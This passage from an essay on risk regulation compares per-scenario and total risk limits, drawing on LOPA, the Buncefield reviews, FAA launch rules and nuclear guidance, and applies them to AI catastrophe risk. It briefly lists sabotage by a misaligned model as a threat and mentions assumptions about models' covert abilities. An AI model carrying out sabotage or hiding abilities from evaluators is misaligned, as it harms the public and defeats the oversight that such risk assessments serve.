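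Much of the skill is in deciding how much credit to give a safeguard. A relief valve often has an isolation valve next to it, which maintenance workers may close and forget to reopen. According to Bridges and colleagues, studies at several companies put the failure probability of relief valves at 0.1% to 2%, but found isolation valves wrongly shut about 1% to 4% of the time, even with tags marking them as sealed open. A later CCPS book therefore set the combined failure probability at 10% until a site proves that its workers do better or installs more reliable protection. In the example, this raises the result to 0.001 a year, which is at the limit. An engineer can tell from that result which valve to fix, but could not tell from a figure for the whole plant.

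### Why the originators object to adding causes

A reactor can burst for several reasons. The table adds two more causes to the example, with the original figure for the relief valve.

| Cause | Times a year | Alarm response fails | Relief valve fails | Bursts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Cooling fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Operator opens the wrong valve | 0.1 | No credit | 0.01 | 0.001 |

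The alarm gets no credit in the last row because the operator's mistake started that scenario, and LOPA's rules don't allow an analyst to rely on the same work group twice in one scenario. Each of the three scenarios meets the limit of 0.001, but their total of 0.0012 exceeds it.

An analyst might add the causes first, to get 0.3 a year, and then multiply by both safeguards. Her answer would be 0.0003, a quarter of the correct total. If she left out the alarm because it does not help with every cause, she would get 0.003, two and a half times the correct total. The Process Improvement Institute, the consultancy where Bridges and Dowell work, objects to adding the causes first. It argues that similar accidents in a chemical plant often have diverse causes, that the safeguards do not apply to all of them, and that the causes may share a cause of their own, such as human error. It says CCPS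 allows analysts to add up scenarios but not the frequencies of initiating events.

The objection therefore does not apply to adding the figures in the last column of the table, because the analyst has already matched each cause with the safeguards that work against it. The eight sector estimates in the infrastructure example are finished results of the same kind, so a reviewer could add them without making this mistake.

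The institute recommends fault trees and event trees for combining causes. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it, while an event tree starts from one failure and follows what happens as each safeguard works or doesn't. These methods can account for a shared failure that LOPA would miss, but they take far longer, and the institute thinks they are necessary for about 1% of scenarios at most. It considers a team's qualitative judgment enough for about 95%, and LOPA enough for most of the rest. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical encyclopedia, likewise describes LOPA as originally a method for a single cause and consequence, and fault trees and event trees as better suited to complex accidents.

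However, *Risk Criteria Selection and the Impacts on the LOPA Process*, a conference paper, reports that several companies prefer to sum the causes of a single consequence, because this ensures that a safety system is reliable enough to deal with all of them. If ten causes can each trigger the same emergency shutdown, the system has to work ten times as often as an analyst looking at any one cause would assume.

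Bridges and Dowell have a professional stake in this dispute, since their consultancy is paid to perform LOPA and they helped write the rules they are defending. But they also tell clients to use LOPA much less. They expected companies to apply it to a few percent of scenarios, and they complain that some clients insist on applying it to all of them.

### Rough numbers and unreliable totals

Another argument against adding is that the estimates are imprecise. Bridges and colleagues say that any factor in a LOPA calculation may be ten times too high or too low, and that the industry has tended to overestimate risk. If an analyst rounds every estimate up, the total for a large plant may be absurdly high.

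If a site had 1,000 scenarios, each exactly at a limit of 0.001 accidents a year, adding them up would predict one accident every year. The Process Improvement Institute says that its own site models, made decades ago, and the histories of real plants suggest about one accident in a hundred years, but it gives no data to support this.

The institute attributes part of the gap to simple addition, which omits the fault-tree terms that correct for overlap. That correction explains very little of the gap. With 1,000 unrelated scenarios, each at the limit of 0.001 a year, the chance of at least one accident in a year would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, which is still far from 1%. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as cautious estimates or scenarios that lie well below the limit. If the scenarios lie well below the limit, adding them is sound. A thousand scenarios that average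 0.00001 a year add up to 0.01, the figure the institute reports. A reviewer should therefore add the estimates themselves instead of multiplying the number of scenarios by the limit.

*Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024) raises a similar concern about plants where several control loops share a logic solver, the unit that processes their signals. According to the abstract, adding the failure rates of all the loops can produce an unrealistic total. But the abstract also attributes about 1% of loop failures to the logic solver. Counting those failures several times would inflate the total by at most about 1%, so any serious exaggeration would have to come from the failure rates themselves.

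Exaggerated totals can do harm. Bridges and colleagues describe companies that install safety systems they don't need, which then shut the plant down by mistake, and restarting a plant can itself cause accidents. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* makes the broader point that caution about an uncertain risk may not protect people if it exposes them to more of a known one.

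Totals can also be far too low, as Bridges and colleagues show with nuclear power. They report that operators seeking licenses put the total chance of a meltdown, across all scenarios, at one in a million per reactor each year. They count eight meltdowns worldwide in about 9,000 reactor-years, or nearly one in a thousand. Three of the eight, they say, occurred in countries that do not allow open reporting, but the five published cases alone give a rate more than 500 times the calculated one. They conclude that a calculated risk below 1 in 10,000 a year is meaningless, because at that level mistakes by the same operators and maintenance workers outweigh all other sources of risk.

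This is a good reason to distrust a very low total, but it applies just as much to a very low figure for one scenario. Bridges and colleagues expect the failure rates in a plant to drift in the same direction, because they all depend on the same management. If maintenance deteriorates, hundreds of scenarios may become more likely at once. An analyst who judges them separately might find that each still passes, even though the plant has become much more dangerous.

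The case is most persuasive when it treats the limit as a design rule and makes no claim about the plant's total risk. Engineers use the rule to decide when a scenario needs another safeguard, which leaves them time to maintain the safeguards and look for scenarios that nobody has thought of. The institute says it has never seen an accident where two protection layers were properly designed and maintained. It credits low accident rates to firm control of human error, good engineering standards and frequent reporting of near misses, and gives little credit to statistical estimation. But it also reports that most companies set a second limit for the whole site, typically 0.01 a year, alongside 0.001 for each scenario. AI developers who adopted only the limit for each scenario would be leaving out the limit on the total, and they don't have decades of plant history from which to judge how well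 the rule works.

### Deriving a scenario limit from a total

*Single Scenario Risk Criteria* (2009) describes a method for deriving the limit on a single scenario, meaning one cause and one consequence, from a government authority's limits on the risk to an individual and to society. In the simplest derivation, a company divides the total limit by the number of scenarios it expects.

The institute's site limit of 0.01 a year has room for only ten scenarios at its scenario limit of 0.001. A site with 1,000 scenarios can meet both limits only if the average scenario carries at most a hundredth of the risk it is allowed. The company could instead limit every scenario to an equal share, 0.00001, but Bridges and colleagues regard figures that low as meaningless. A scenario limit large enough to be useful may therefore keep the site within its own limit only if most scenarios stay far below theirs.

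The best-documented derivation is that of Concorde's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. According to the FAA, the British authorities began with a severe accident rate of about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of those accidents. That gave a target of one in 10 million for all system failures, which they divided among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text, states that the figure of a hundred is assumed "arbitrarily."

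If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit and none overlapping, system failures would cause a catastrophe once in a million flight hours. That is ten times the target and the same rate the British authorities had started with for severe accidents from all causes. A fleet flying 50 million hours a year would average 50 catastrophic accidents a year from system failures instead of five. To meet the target, the regulator would have to cut the limit for each condition to one in 10 billion.

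Manufacturers cannot easily inflate the number of failure conditions, because each is defined by its effect on the aircraft. The FAA expects manufacturers to include every contributing combination of failures when they calculate a condition's probability. In the agency's worked example, there are seven combinations, and their probabilities must add up to on the order of one in a billion or less. Under LOPA, an analyst could have compared each of the seven with the limit separately. The FAA also describes a final assessment of the aircraft as a whole. Because aviation rules already require manufacturers to add causes together, aviation's record is weak evidence for judging every cause alone.

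Regulators can also keep using the derived number where the assumption behind it no longer holds. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the same one-in-a-billion limit to electric vertical-takeoff aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. The protection this gives will depend on how many catastrophic failure conditions those aircraft have, which may be very different from the assumed hundred.

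An AI regulator would face the same problem if it divided a total risk limit of 1% among ten threats to get a limit of 0.1% for each. The individual limits would add up to that total only if the regulator held developers to ten threats.

### Risks small enough to ignore

The *de minimis* principle in ethics and law is a bolder version of the same idea. It lets a decision-maker ignore a sufficiently small risk or treat it quite differently from larger ones, and is named after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish this from accepting a risk. An engineer who accepts a scenario's risk has considered it and can still include it in a total, whereas she excludes a *de minimis* risk before weighing her options.

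American regulators use such thresholds widely. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) gives several examples, including the lifetime cancer risk of one in a million that the Environmental Protection Agency uses when deciding whether to clean up abandoned waste sites. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration does not regulate a workplace carcinogen if the risk over a working lifetime is substantially below one in a thousand.

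The principle is appealing because nobody can attend to every possible misfortune. Martin Smith, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, points out that people ignore small risks all the time, such as the risk of a fatal accident when they get into a car. Regulators have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Adler notes that infinitely many curves could describe how a dose of a chemical relates to harm, so an analyst has to leave most of them out. He concludes that only decision-makers' limited time and ability could justify the thresholds. But he finds that nobody has a good way to tell which thresholds save enough effort to justify the errors they cause.

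Some decision theorists also defend the principle because tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes can lead to absurd choices. In the St. Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The chance of each result halves as the prize doubles, so each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected payout, and the sum is infinite. Hardly anyone would pay even $1,000 to play. A player who ignores any result less likely than one in a million counts only the first nineteen tosses and values the game at $19.

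That solution depends on how the player describes the results. Each game length from 20 tosses upward has a probability below one in a million. But a player who groups these lengths into one result, "the game lasts at least 20 tosses," cannot ignore them, because that result has a probability of 1 in 524,288, or nearly two in a million.

### Where to set the threshold

Lundgren and Stefánsson build on earlier work by the philosopher Martin Peterson, who rejected three ways of setting a threshold. He considered a fixed number such as one in a million arbitrary, because a risk slightly above it is hardly different. Ignoring any risk no greater than its natural counterpart could mean ignoring serious risks, because some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious. Ignoring risks whose effects nobody can detect would make the threshold depend on how common such deaths already are. A chemical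 that adds half a percentage point to the chance of death may produce identifiable victims if such deaths are otherwise almost unknown, but go undetected if they are common. Peterson settled on a threshold without a sharp boundary, with a lifetime risk of one in a trillion clearly below it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death may be too high if enough people face it. In a population of 10^20 (a hundred billion billion), it would mean about 100 million deaths. The threshold must therefore depend on context, including how many people are exposed.

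Suppose a new chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, and 10,000 town councils, each representing 1,000 people, decide separately whether to allow it. The chance of a death in any one town is about 0.1%, which each council might consider negligible. But if every council applies the principle of ignoring negligible risks and allows the chemical, about ten of the 10 million people will probably die, and the chance that nobody dies is roughly 1 in 22,000.

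The alternative, applying the principle to the whole population over time, would require a regulator to predict the long-run effects of the chemical and of others that companies may introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody with ordinary abilities could do this, and that requiring it would defeat the purpose of a principle meant to save effort.

### Attempts to rescue the principle

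A defender could try to fix one correct way of dividing outcomes, but Adler's definitions suggest why this is hard. He treats an outcome as a set of possible worlds, each a complete history of the universe. If every history counts as a separate outcome, each is so improbable that a decision-maker could ignore them all. She could ignore nothing if histories are grouped as broadly as "something terrible happens", because that outcome is probable enough to count. The defender needs a reason to choose a particular division between these extremes.

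Regulators often judge a substance by how much it adds to one person's risk of death. This prevents a company from dividing a person's risk by month or by organ, but not by source. Ten substances that each add a risk of 0.9 in a million pass separately, while someone exposed to all ten faces an added risk of nine in a million. The National Academies volume recommends that the definition of a *de minimis* risk take multiple sources into account, and says that aggregating them "has not received sufficient attention."

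The same volume discusses a proposal that the law treat some nuclear accidents as acts of God, with society paying the compensation. An accident would qualify if its consequences exceeded a certain level and its calculated probability was below about one in a billion a year. But almost any accident becomes that improbable if an investigator describes it valve by valve and minute by minute, so the proposal would need a rule about how much detail to include before anyone could apply it.

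Smith has proposed a threshold based on how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable. For example, a particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but its winning would not be abnormal. This threshold gives some protection against splitting, because a group of alternatives is as normal as its most normal member. If a catastrophic attack on infrastructure would not be abnormal, then in at least one of the eight sectors such an attack would not be abnormal either, so an analyst could not make every piece negligible. The drawback is that a group of abnormal outcomes remains abnormal however many she adds, even if it is almost certain that one of them will happen.

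Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023) offers three arguments against this theory. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers these arguments and outlines ways to modify the theory, so the dispute remains open.

Aven and Seif defend the de minimis principle as a useful perspective for people who manage risk. Stefánsson and Lundgren respond to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). The two had already argued in 2020 that their dilemma remains even if we ignore a small risk only when the evidence about it is strong, because it arises at every level of confidence for which someone sets a threshold. In the infrastructure example, better evidence would make the eight estimates more trustworthy but would not reduce their sum.

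A practical compromise is to limit both the number of risks a developer may ignore and the size of each. For example, a regulator could let a developer set aside up to 20 threats, each below 0.001% a year. Together they would add less than 0.02% a year, and nobody would have to estimate each one precisely, which answers part of the complaint that assessing total risk is too demanding. The developer would still have to show that the threats could not combine into something worse. It could not use the exemption to hide the 0.4% infrastructure threat, because it would have to split that threat into more than 400 pieces and could exempt only 20.

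## The case for a limit on the total

A regulator that exempts 20 small threats can accept them safely because it knows the most risk they can add up to. Paul Baybutt, a specialist in process safety, wants companies to know the same total for all the scenarios in a chemical plant. *Allocation of risk tolerance criteria* (Baybutt, 2014) discusses how a company can divide a limit for a whole facility among its scenarios. According to a summary of the article by the consultancy Primatech, also titled *Allocation of Risk Tolerance Criteria*, limits for the facility are "the only truly meaningful" ones. A worker near a reactor is exposed to every scenario that can reach her, so the figure for one scenario is not enough to judge her safety. The company therefore has to decide how much risk the whole plant may impose on her, and derive the limit for each scenario from that.

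### Dividing a plant's limit among its scenarios

The company sets a limit on the yearly chance that the plant will kill any one person. It then estimates the largest number of scenarios that could kill the same person and divides the limit by that number.

In Primatech's example, 1,000 scenarios at a plant could each kill someone, but no more than 100 could kill any one person. The company should divide its limit for one person by 100. If that limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, each scenario gets a limit of 1 in a million a year. A worker exposed to 100 scenarios, all exactly at that limit, faces a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Dividing by 1,000 would make each scenario's limit ten times stricter than needed to keep her risk within the limit for one person, because the other 900 scenarios cannot kill her.

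Those 900 scenarios still endanger other people. If each of the 1,000 scenarios had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the plant would have a fatal accident about once in 1,000 years, even though nobody's own risk exceeded 1 in 10,000. Companies therefore need a second limit, on the risk to the group. Primatech considers this limit harder to divide because more scenarios contribute to it and they kill different numbers of people. Companies often express a group limit as a curve that gives, for each number of deaths, the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. An accident that kills 50 people also counts as one that kills at least ten, so an analyst has to convert the curve into a separate frequency for each number of deaths before dividing the limit. The analyst also has to count the scenarios that cause each number of deaths.

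A limit on AI catastrophes resembles a group limit. Any threat on the list could cause the catastrophe the regulator wants to prevent, so the regulator would have to divide the limit by the full number of threats. An AI developer could not exclude most of its list the way the plant excludes 900 scenarios.

### Why the divisor needs checking

Analysts can easily count too few scenarios. Primatech points out that an accident that kills many people also counts toward the risk to each person it could kill, and that it may start in a part of the site where that person doesn't work. An analyst who counts only the single-death accidents in one unit will divide the total limit by too small a number and set every scenario limit too high.

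The right divisor also changes over time. Suppose the company builds a new unit with 50 more scenarios that could kill the same worker, each at one in a million. Her risk rises to 1.5 in 10,000, although every scenario still passes. To restore the original protection, the company would have to divide by 150, which lowers each limit to about 0.67 in a million. Scenarios that passed years ago could then fail, so the company has a reason to keep the old divisor. Primatech says companies must do the allocation separately for each facility, and by the same logic they must repeat it whenever a facility gains scenarios.

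A risk limit for each scenario depends on how many scenarios it assumes. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets*, proposed limits for LOPA based on British criteria for whole sites. The British regulator considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. The corresponding figure for a single death is 50 times higher, or 1 in 100, and the regulator treats 1 in 10,000 as broadly acceptable. The midpoint between these two figures on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000. Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, explain that the proposal assumes ten scenarios contribute to the risk, so an existing site's target for each scenario with one death is a tenth of the midpoint, or 1 in 10,000 a year. A site with 40 such scenarios, all at the target, would carry four times the intended risk.

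Baybutt also raises the problem of defining scenarios "uniquely and equivalently." One team may record a pump failure as a single scenario, while another records separate failures of the seal, the bearing and the motor. The two teams would get different divisors for the same pump. As the arithmetic for equal shares showed, a team can also choose its scenario definitions so that a large risk passes.

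Adding up the estimates avoids the problem. According to Stanley and colleagues, Baybutt suggested in 2012 that analysts sum the frequencies of all the LOPA scenarios that could affect a given location. The sum is the risk to an imaginary person standing there, and an analyst can compare it directly with the limit for one person. The pump contributes the same amount whether it appears as one scenario or three. The company can still use scenario limits for everyday design decisions and use the sum to check whether those limits are working.

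### What reviewers found after Buncefield

In December 2005 a gasoline tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed, spilling about 300 tonnes of fuel before the vapor exploded. A task group from industry and government then suggested that depots use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable their overfill protection had to be. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of the resulting studies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, seven of them in detail.

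Most of the studies used a limit of one in a million a year for "all risks," and the reviewers could not tell what that phrase meant. In several studies, the limit might have covered everything on the site that could kill a worker, or only the overflow of one tank. If a company applied the full limit to each tank at a depot with ten tanks, it would be accepting a risk of ten in a million a year from overflows alone.

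An analysis at one company with ten tanks was a nearly exact example of splitting. The analyst multiplied the frequency of one cause of overflow, a ship carrying too much fuel, by one-ninth, the chance that a given tank would be affected. Chambers and colleagues pointed out that the company should then have reduced the limit to match the number of tanks, but had not.

The mistake made no practical difference, because that cause contributed about 3 in a billion a year to a total of about 2 in 1,000 for all causes. For another cause, the same analyst multiplied by nine to allow for the number of wrong tanks an operator might choose, which the reviewers thought was probably too cautious. The study also concluded that the site needed better protection. An analyst trying to evade the limit is unlikely to have done all this, so the case suggests confusion more than bad faith.

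Another company divided its risk limit by ten to allow for the other dangers its workers faced. It then assigned 60% of the reduced limit to one tank, because that tank received 60% of the imported gasoline. This gave the tank a limit of 0.6 in a million a year, which the reviewers considered reasonable.

Several studies also underestimated the frequencies they compared with the limit. Their analysts broke a cause into separate human errors and multiplied the probabilities as if the errors were independent. One study assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that a ship carried more fuel than its papers showed, a 1 in 1,000 chance that an inspector missed it, and a 1 in 10 chance that the tank operator missed it too. With 14 ethanol deliveries a year, this cause would threaten an overflow about once in 700,000 years. A limit on the total would not catch this error, because the total would be too low as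 well.

Chambers and colleagues show that competent consultants can compare a figure for one hazard with a limit meant for all hazards without noticing the mistake. They accepted the documents as accurate and did not inspect the sites. Their sample was small and came from one industry, so it cannot show how common such errors are elsewhere.

### The guidance that followed

In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (December 2009), the Process Safety Leadership Group listed "all hazard risk targets applied to single events" and the mishandling of limits shared between tanks among the common failings. The group told depots that a study of one scenario does not cover everything that could harm a person, so they should also check the total risk to individuals. Depots could either add the risk of a tank overflow to the other risks and compare the sum with the full limit, or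 compare the overflow risk alone with a smaller limit derived for it.

For groups of people, the guidance still limits each scenario separately. A depot assesses one tank at a time, and an explosion that could kill 11 to 50 people is broadly acceptable if its likelihood is below 1 in 10 million a year. Ten tanks just below that limit would have a combined risk of nearly 1 in a million a year. The guidance therefore says that a site with ten or more tanks may need a separate assessment of their combined risk, unless the assessments of individual and societal risk already cover it.

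It also takes a position in the dispute about adding causes. An analyst may use LOPA after listing the causes of an overflow, as long as her version can treat each cause separately and then combine them. Working in this order avoids the mistake that Bridges and colleagues' consultancy warns about.

The British authorities then asked the 50 sites with tanks of this kind for new studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application of LOPA* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reports that the supporting evidence had improved in some studies, but that many still did not adequately describe their maximum tolerable risk. It recommends that each study state whether its limit applies to a scenario, an individual or society. An AI regulator could ask for the same one-sentence statement in a developer's safety case.

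### One limit for three hazards

For rocket launches, an American regulator replaced separate limits with a limit on the total. The limits apply to the expected number of public casualties, which is the average number of people a launch would seriously injure or kill if it were repeated many times. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) set three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast. Each limit covered the whole flight to orbit, so an operator could not divide a hazard by stage of flight.

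A launch could break these rules even if its total risk was lower than the total they allowed. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* concerned a Falcon 9 rocket whose first stage was to fly back to Cape Canaveral. Nearly all the risk came from debris: 76 in a million from the ascent and flyback, 7 from flying over Europe, and less than 3 from disposing of the upper stage. The total was below 86 in a million, but debris alone was far above the limit of 30 for each hazard, so the operator needed a waiver. A launch with 30 in a million from each hazard would not have needed one, even though its total risk would have been slightly higher.

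The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) combined the three hazards under one limit of 1 in 10,000. The agency's main reason was that the Air Force and NASA had both adopted the same combined limit in 2010, the Air Force after more than 5,000 launches under the older figure. The law also allowed the FAA to regulate only as far as public safety required. The agency expected to issue fewer waivers, which it estimated would save industry and government $8.3 million to $16.7 million. No commenter opposed adding the hazards together.

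The FAA stated the new limit to one significant digit, so a launch with an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. The limit therefore rose by more than the nominal change from a combined 90 in a million to 100. ACTA, a company that had developed a tool for estimating launch risk, objected that rounding raised the limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. Even for the Delta II rocket, which had failed nine times in 227 launches, valid methods gave chances of failure from less than 2% to more than 4%.

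The same rule also split another total. Missions with a reusable vehicle used to have one limit for launch and reentry together, and now each phase has its own. ACTA noticed that a spacecraft that broke down in orbit and later fell to Earth would count under neither limit. The FAA agreed, and explained that the law lets it license only deliberate reentries. It kept a single limit for suborbital flights, because a vehicle that doesn't reach orbit must come down. The limit on risk to any one person stayed at one in a million, applied to each hazard for expendable rockets and to the whole mission for reusable vehicles.

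The current launch rule, eCFR's *Safety criteria*, still counts debris, toxic release and blast together as one collective risk and leaves the FAA to decide on any other hazard.

Limits on expected casualties have an advantage over limits on probability because expected casualties add up exactly, even when the hazards are closely linked. The FAA therefore doesn't need to correct for overlap, and an AI regulator could use expected deaths in the same way. The drawback is that one disaster with 10,000 deaths counts the same as 10,000 accidents with one death each, and most people who worry about AI catastrophes do not consider those equivalent.

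### Chemicals that are harmless alone

Toxicologists have tested whether exposures that each pass separately can do harm together. In *Something from "Nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) mixed eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone estrogen, including bisphenol A, which is used in plastics, and measured the effect on yeast cells engineered to respond to estrogen. Each chemical was present below the highest concentration at which it had shown no detectable effect on its own in the same test. They balanced the amounts by strength so that no single chemical could account for the result.

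The mixture had a substantial effect. The researchers compared several ways of predicting it, and the most accurate was to add the doses after adjusting for strength. Eight similar chemicals, each at half its no-effect level, act on the cells like any one of them at four times its no-effect level. Adding the separate effects gave predictions that were clearly too low, because eight effects close to zero add up to very little.

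The experiment exposed yeast to chemicals that act in the same way, so it does not show that all small exposures accumulate. But it is a reason for caution about adding separate estimates, because the total can be too low when the causes reinforce one another. The same problem arises in the earlier example of coordinated attacks on five sectors that are catastrophic only in combination. An analyst following the toxicologists' method would estimate the attacks' combined effect instead of adding five estimates that are each close to zero.

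The European Commission said in its 2020 chemicals strategy that it would assess how to introduce a mixture assessment factor into REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. The factor would divide the safe level for each chemical by a fixed number, to leave room for other chemicals unknown to the manufacturer. At the end of 2025 the Commission had not published its proposal to revise REACH. If it chose a factor of ten, ten similar chemicals at their new limits would together reach one full safe dose, and 20 would reach two. The factor would be easy to apply, but like the aviation limit based on a hundred failure conditions, it would rely on an assumed number, and nobody would know whether that number was right for a particular person.

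### Weak estimates

The most common objection to a total is that one bad estimate can make it unreliable. Suppose a developer lists four threats. It is fairly sure that three of them each carry a risk of about 0.1% a year, but the fourth could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. The total is then between 0.31% and 1.3%, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the fourth threat.

A reviewer who judged the fourth threat alone would be just as uncertain about it. Adding the estimates introduces no new error, and the total shows how much the bad estimate matters to the decision. The total may also be more precise, relative to its size, than the individual estimates. If four threats are each estimated at 0.1% with a typical error of 0.05 percentage points, and the errors are unrelated, they will tend to partly cancel. The typical error in the 0.4% total is then √4 × 0.05, or 0.1 percentage points.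 That is 25% of the total, compared with 50% for each threat.

This benefit disappears if the errors have a common source. When every estimate depends on the same assumption, the typical error in the total is 0.2 points, which is again 50%. Several of Anthropic's ratings for misalignment, for example, assume that its models lack strong covert abilities. A developer should therefore state which estimates share an assumption and give a range for the total that reflects this.

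Nicholls and Smith make a different complaint, that numbers can create a false sense of accuracy. They describe companies that focus on meeting a target and forget that British law requires them to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This is a good argument against treating any limit as a goal, but it does not favor limits for single scenarios over a limit on the total. Nicholls and Smith themselves consider a whole-site limit meaningless when an analyst applies it to one scenario without adjusting it.

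Regulators can also account for uncertainty while keeping a limit on the total. The FAA rounded to one digit, which gives the operator the benefit of the doubt. ACTA preferred to require more analysis and safeguards above 30 in a million, and more again above 100. This graduated approach seems safer for AI, where the estimates are much weaker than for rockets. A developer whose estimated total came near the limit would have to produce better evidence before anyone relied on the small difference between the two.

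### Careful analysts and missing threats

A total limit can also put a developer at a disadvantage for searching thoroughly for threats. If a careful analyst finds 30 threats and a careless one finds ten, the careless one may report a lower total risk and pass.

In one of the 15 Buncefield studies, for example, a company commissioned a detailed analysis of human error and estimated that events capable of starting an overflow would occur about 12 times a year, the highest figure in any of the studies. Another company took its error rates from a table in an international standard and estimated 0.0002 times a year, the lowest. The first study recommended replacing the site's protection system, while the second found no shortfall. The sites held different fuels, and Chambers and colleagues thought the higher figure might be too cautious, but they also thought the lower one was too low.

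Any numerical limit can reward a careless analyst, but a limit on the total at least doesn't penalize detail for its own sake. The total rises only if an analyst discovers a danger that was not on the list, and in that case the system is more dangerous than the developer had believed.

An analyst who discovers a new threat may still hesitate to report it if doing so would block a release. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by reserving part of the total limit for threats that nobody has listed. Suppose the limit is 1% and the reserve is 0.2%. When the analyst finds a new threat of 0.05%, the developer takes that amount from the reserve, which falls to 0.15%, and the total stays the same. This would protect honest analysts only to a degree, because if they kept finding new threats, the regulator would have to conclude that more remained and increase the reserve.

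The reserve is also a partial answer to the objection that a total leaves out unknown threats. Limits for single threats leave them out too, and the omission is harder to notice because nobody claims that a list of separate verdicts is complete. None of the 15 Buncefield studies described its method for identifying the causes of an overflow. Chambers and Pearson found that some of the later studies omitted major causes that the industry already knew from experience. The 2009 guidance recommends starting from the accident and asking "how?" at each level, for start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running.

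Nobody can measure the risk from unknown threats directly, but a regulator could roughly estimate how many are missing by asking two teams to search separately. If one team finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, a method that biologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of 20 × 15/12, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all threats are equally easy to find. The estimate would be too low if some threats are hard for everyone to imagine, and those may be the most important ones. The method also does not measure how large the missing threats are. The regulator would still have to judge how large the reserve should be, and it should do so before it sees the developer's total.

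### The infrastructure threat under a total limit

Suppose a regulator limits the risk of catastrophe from all of a developer's systems to 1% a year, including a reserve of 0.2%. The developer lists the infrastructure threat and two others.

| Entry | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on infrastructure | 0.40% | 0.20% to 0.80% |
| Biological weapons | 0.20% | 0.05% to 0.60% |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | 0.15% | 0.02% to 0.60% |
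| Reserve for unlisted threats | 0.20% | Fixed |
| Total | 0.95% | 0.47% to 2.20% |

With a limit of 0.1% on each threat, all three threats would fail as single entries. The developer could make them pass by dividing the infrastructure threat into four equal parts and each of the others into two. This would not help under the total limit, because the eight entries would still add up to 0.75% before the reserve.

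The developer passes on its best estimates, with 0.05 percentage points to spare, but the total is more than twice the limit at the top of the ranges. The regulator therefore has to announce in advance which figure it will use. The top figure assumes that all three best estimates are too low, which would be harsh if the estimates were unrelated but reasonable if they shared a doubtful assumption. If the regulator chose a figure in between, it would need to explain how the developer should calculate it.

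A limit on the total also lets the developer choose where to reduce risk. If stricter identity checks halved the infrastructure threat, the total would fall to 0.75%. The developer might find this cheaper than improving all three sets of safeguards, and the public would be just as safe as if the same reduction had come from elsewhere. A regulator who didn't want to rely so heavily on one estimate could keep a separate limit for large single threats, as British practice keeps separate limits for individuals and for society.

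A developer near the limit would still have a reason to underestimate risk, since reducing each of the three estimates by a fifth would lower the total by 0.15 points. But splitting the threat models would no longer help the developer. This helps the reviewer, who can challenge a low estimate with evidence about attackers and safeguards.

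## The case for rules on what counts as one threat

A total limit makes splitting pointless, but engineers still need limits on single scenarios to decide which safeguards to build. A regulator could protect those limits with a grouping rule, which sets in advance which pathways' risks a developer must add together before comparing the sum with the limit. Analysts could still divide a threat as finely as they liked when estimating its risk. Nuclear regulators have thought about such rules for longer than most, because a fault's estimated frequency determines how much protection the operator must provide.

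### Why dividing a nuclear fault would pay

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote *Design Basis Analysis* (2022) to guide its inspectors. Design basis analysis starts from a fault, which is an unplanned departure from normal operation, such as a burst pipe or an operator's mistake. Engineers assume the fault has happened and show, using cautious assumptions, that the plant's safety systems would cope. The analysis is demanding, so ONR expects it only for faults that could cause significant radiation doses and are frequent enough to matter.

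| Estimated frequency of the fault | What ONR typically expects |
|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | Protection of the highest grade, plus a second, independent means that works differently |
| Between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 years | Protection of the highest grade |
| Less than about once in 100,000 years | No design basis analysis, but other analysis and reasonable precautions |

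These boundaries reflect how reliable a safety system can be. A plant may have four identical pumps, but a shared flaw could disable all of them. ONR does not accept claims that such a shared failure is less likely than 1 in 100,000 each time the plant needs the system, and it considers even 1 in 10,000 a challenging claim. It typically stops expecting design basis analysis when a fault and a safety system failure would occur together less than once in 10 million years. A fault that happens once in 1,000 years, with protection that fails one time in 10,000, is at that cut-off. If the fault is more frequent, the plant needs a second line of protection.

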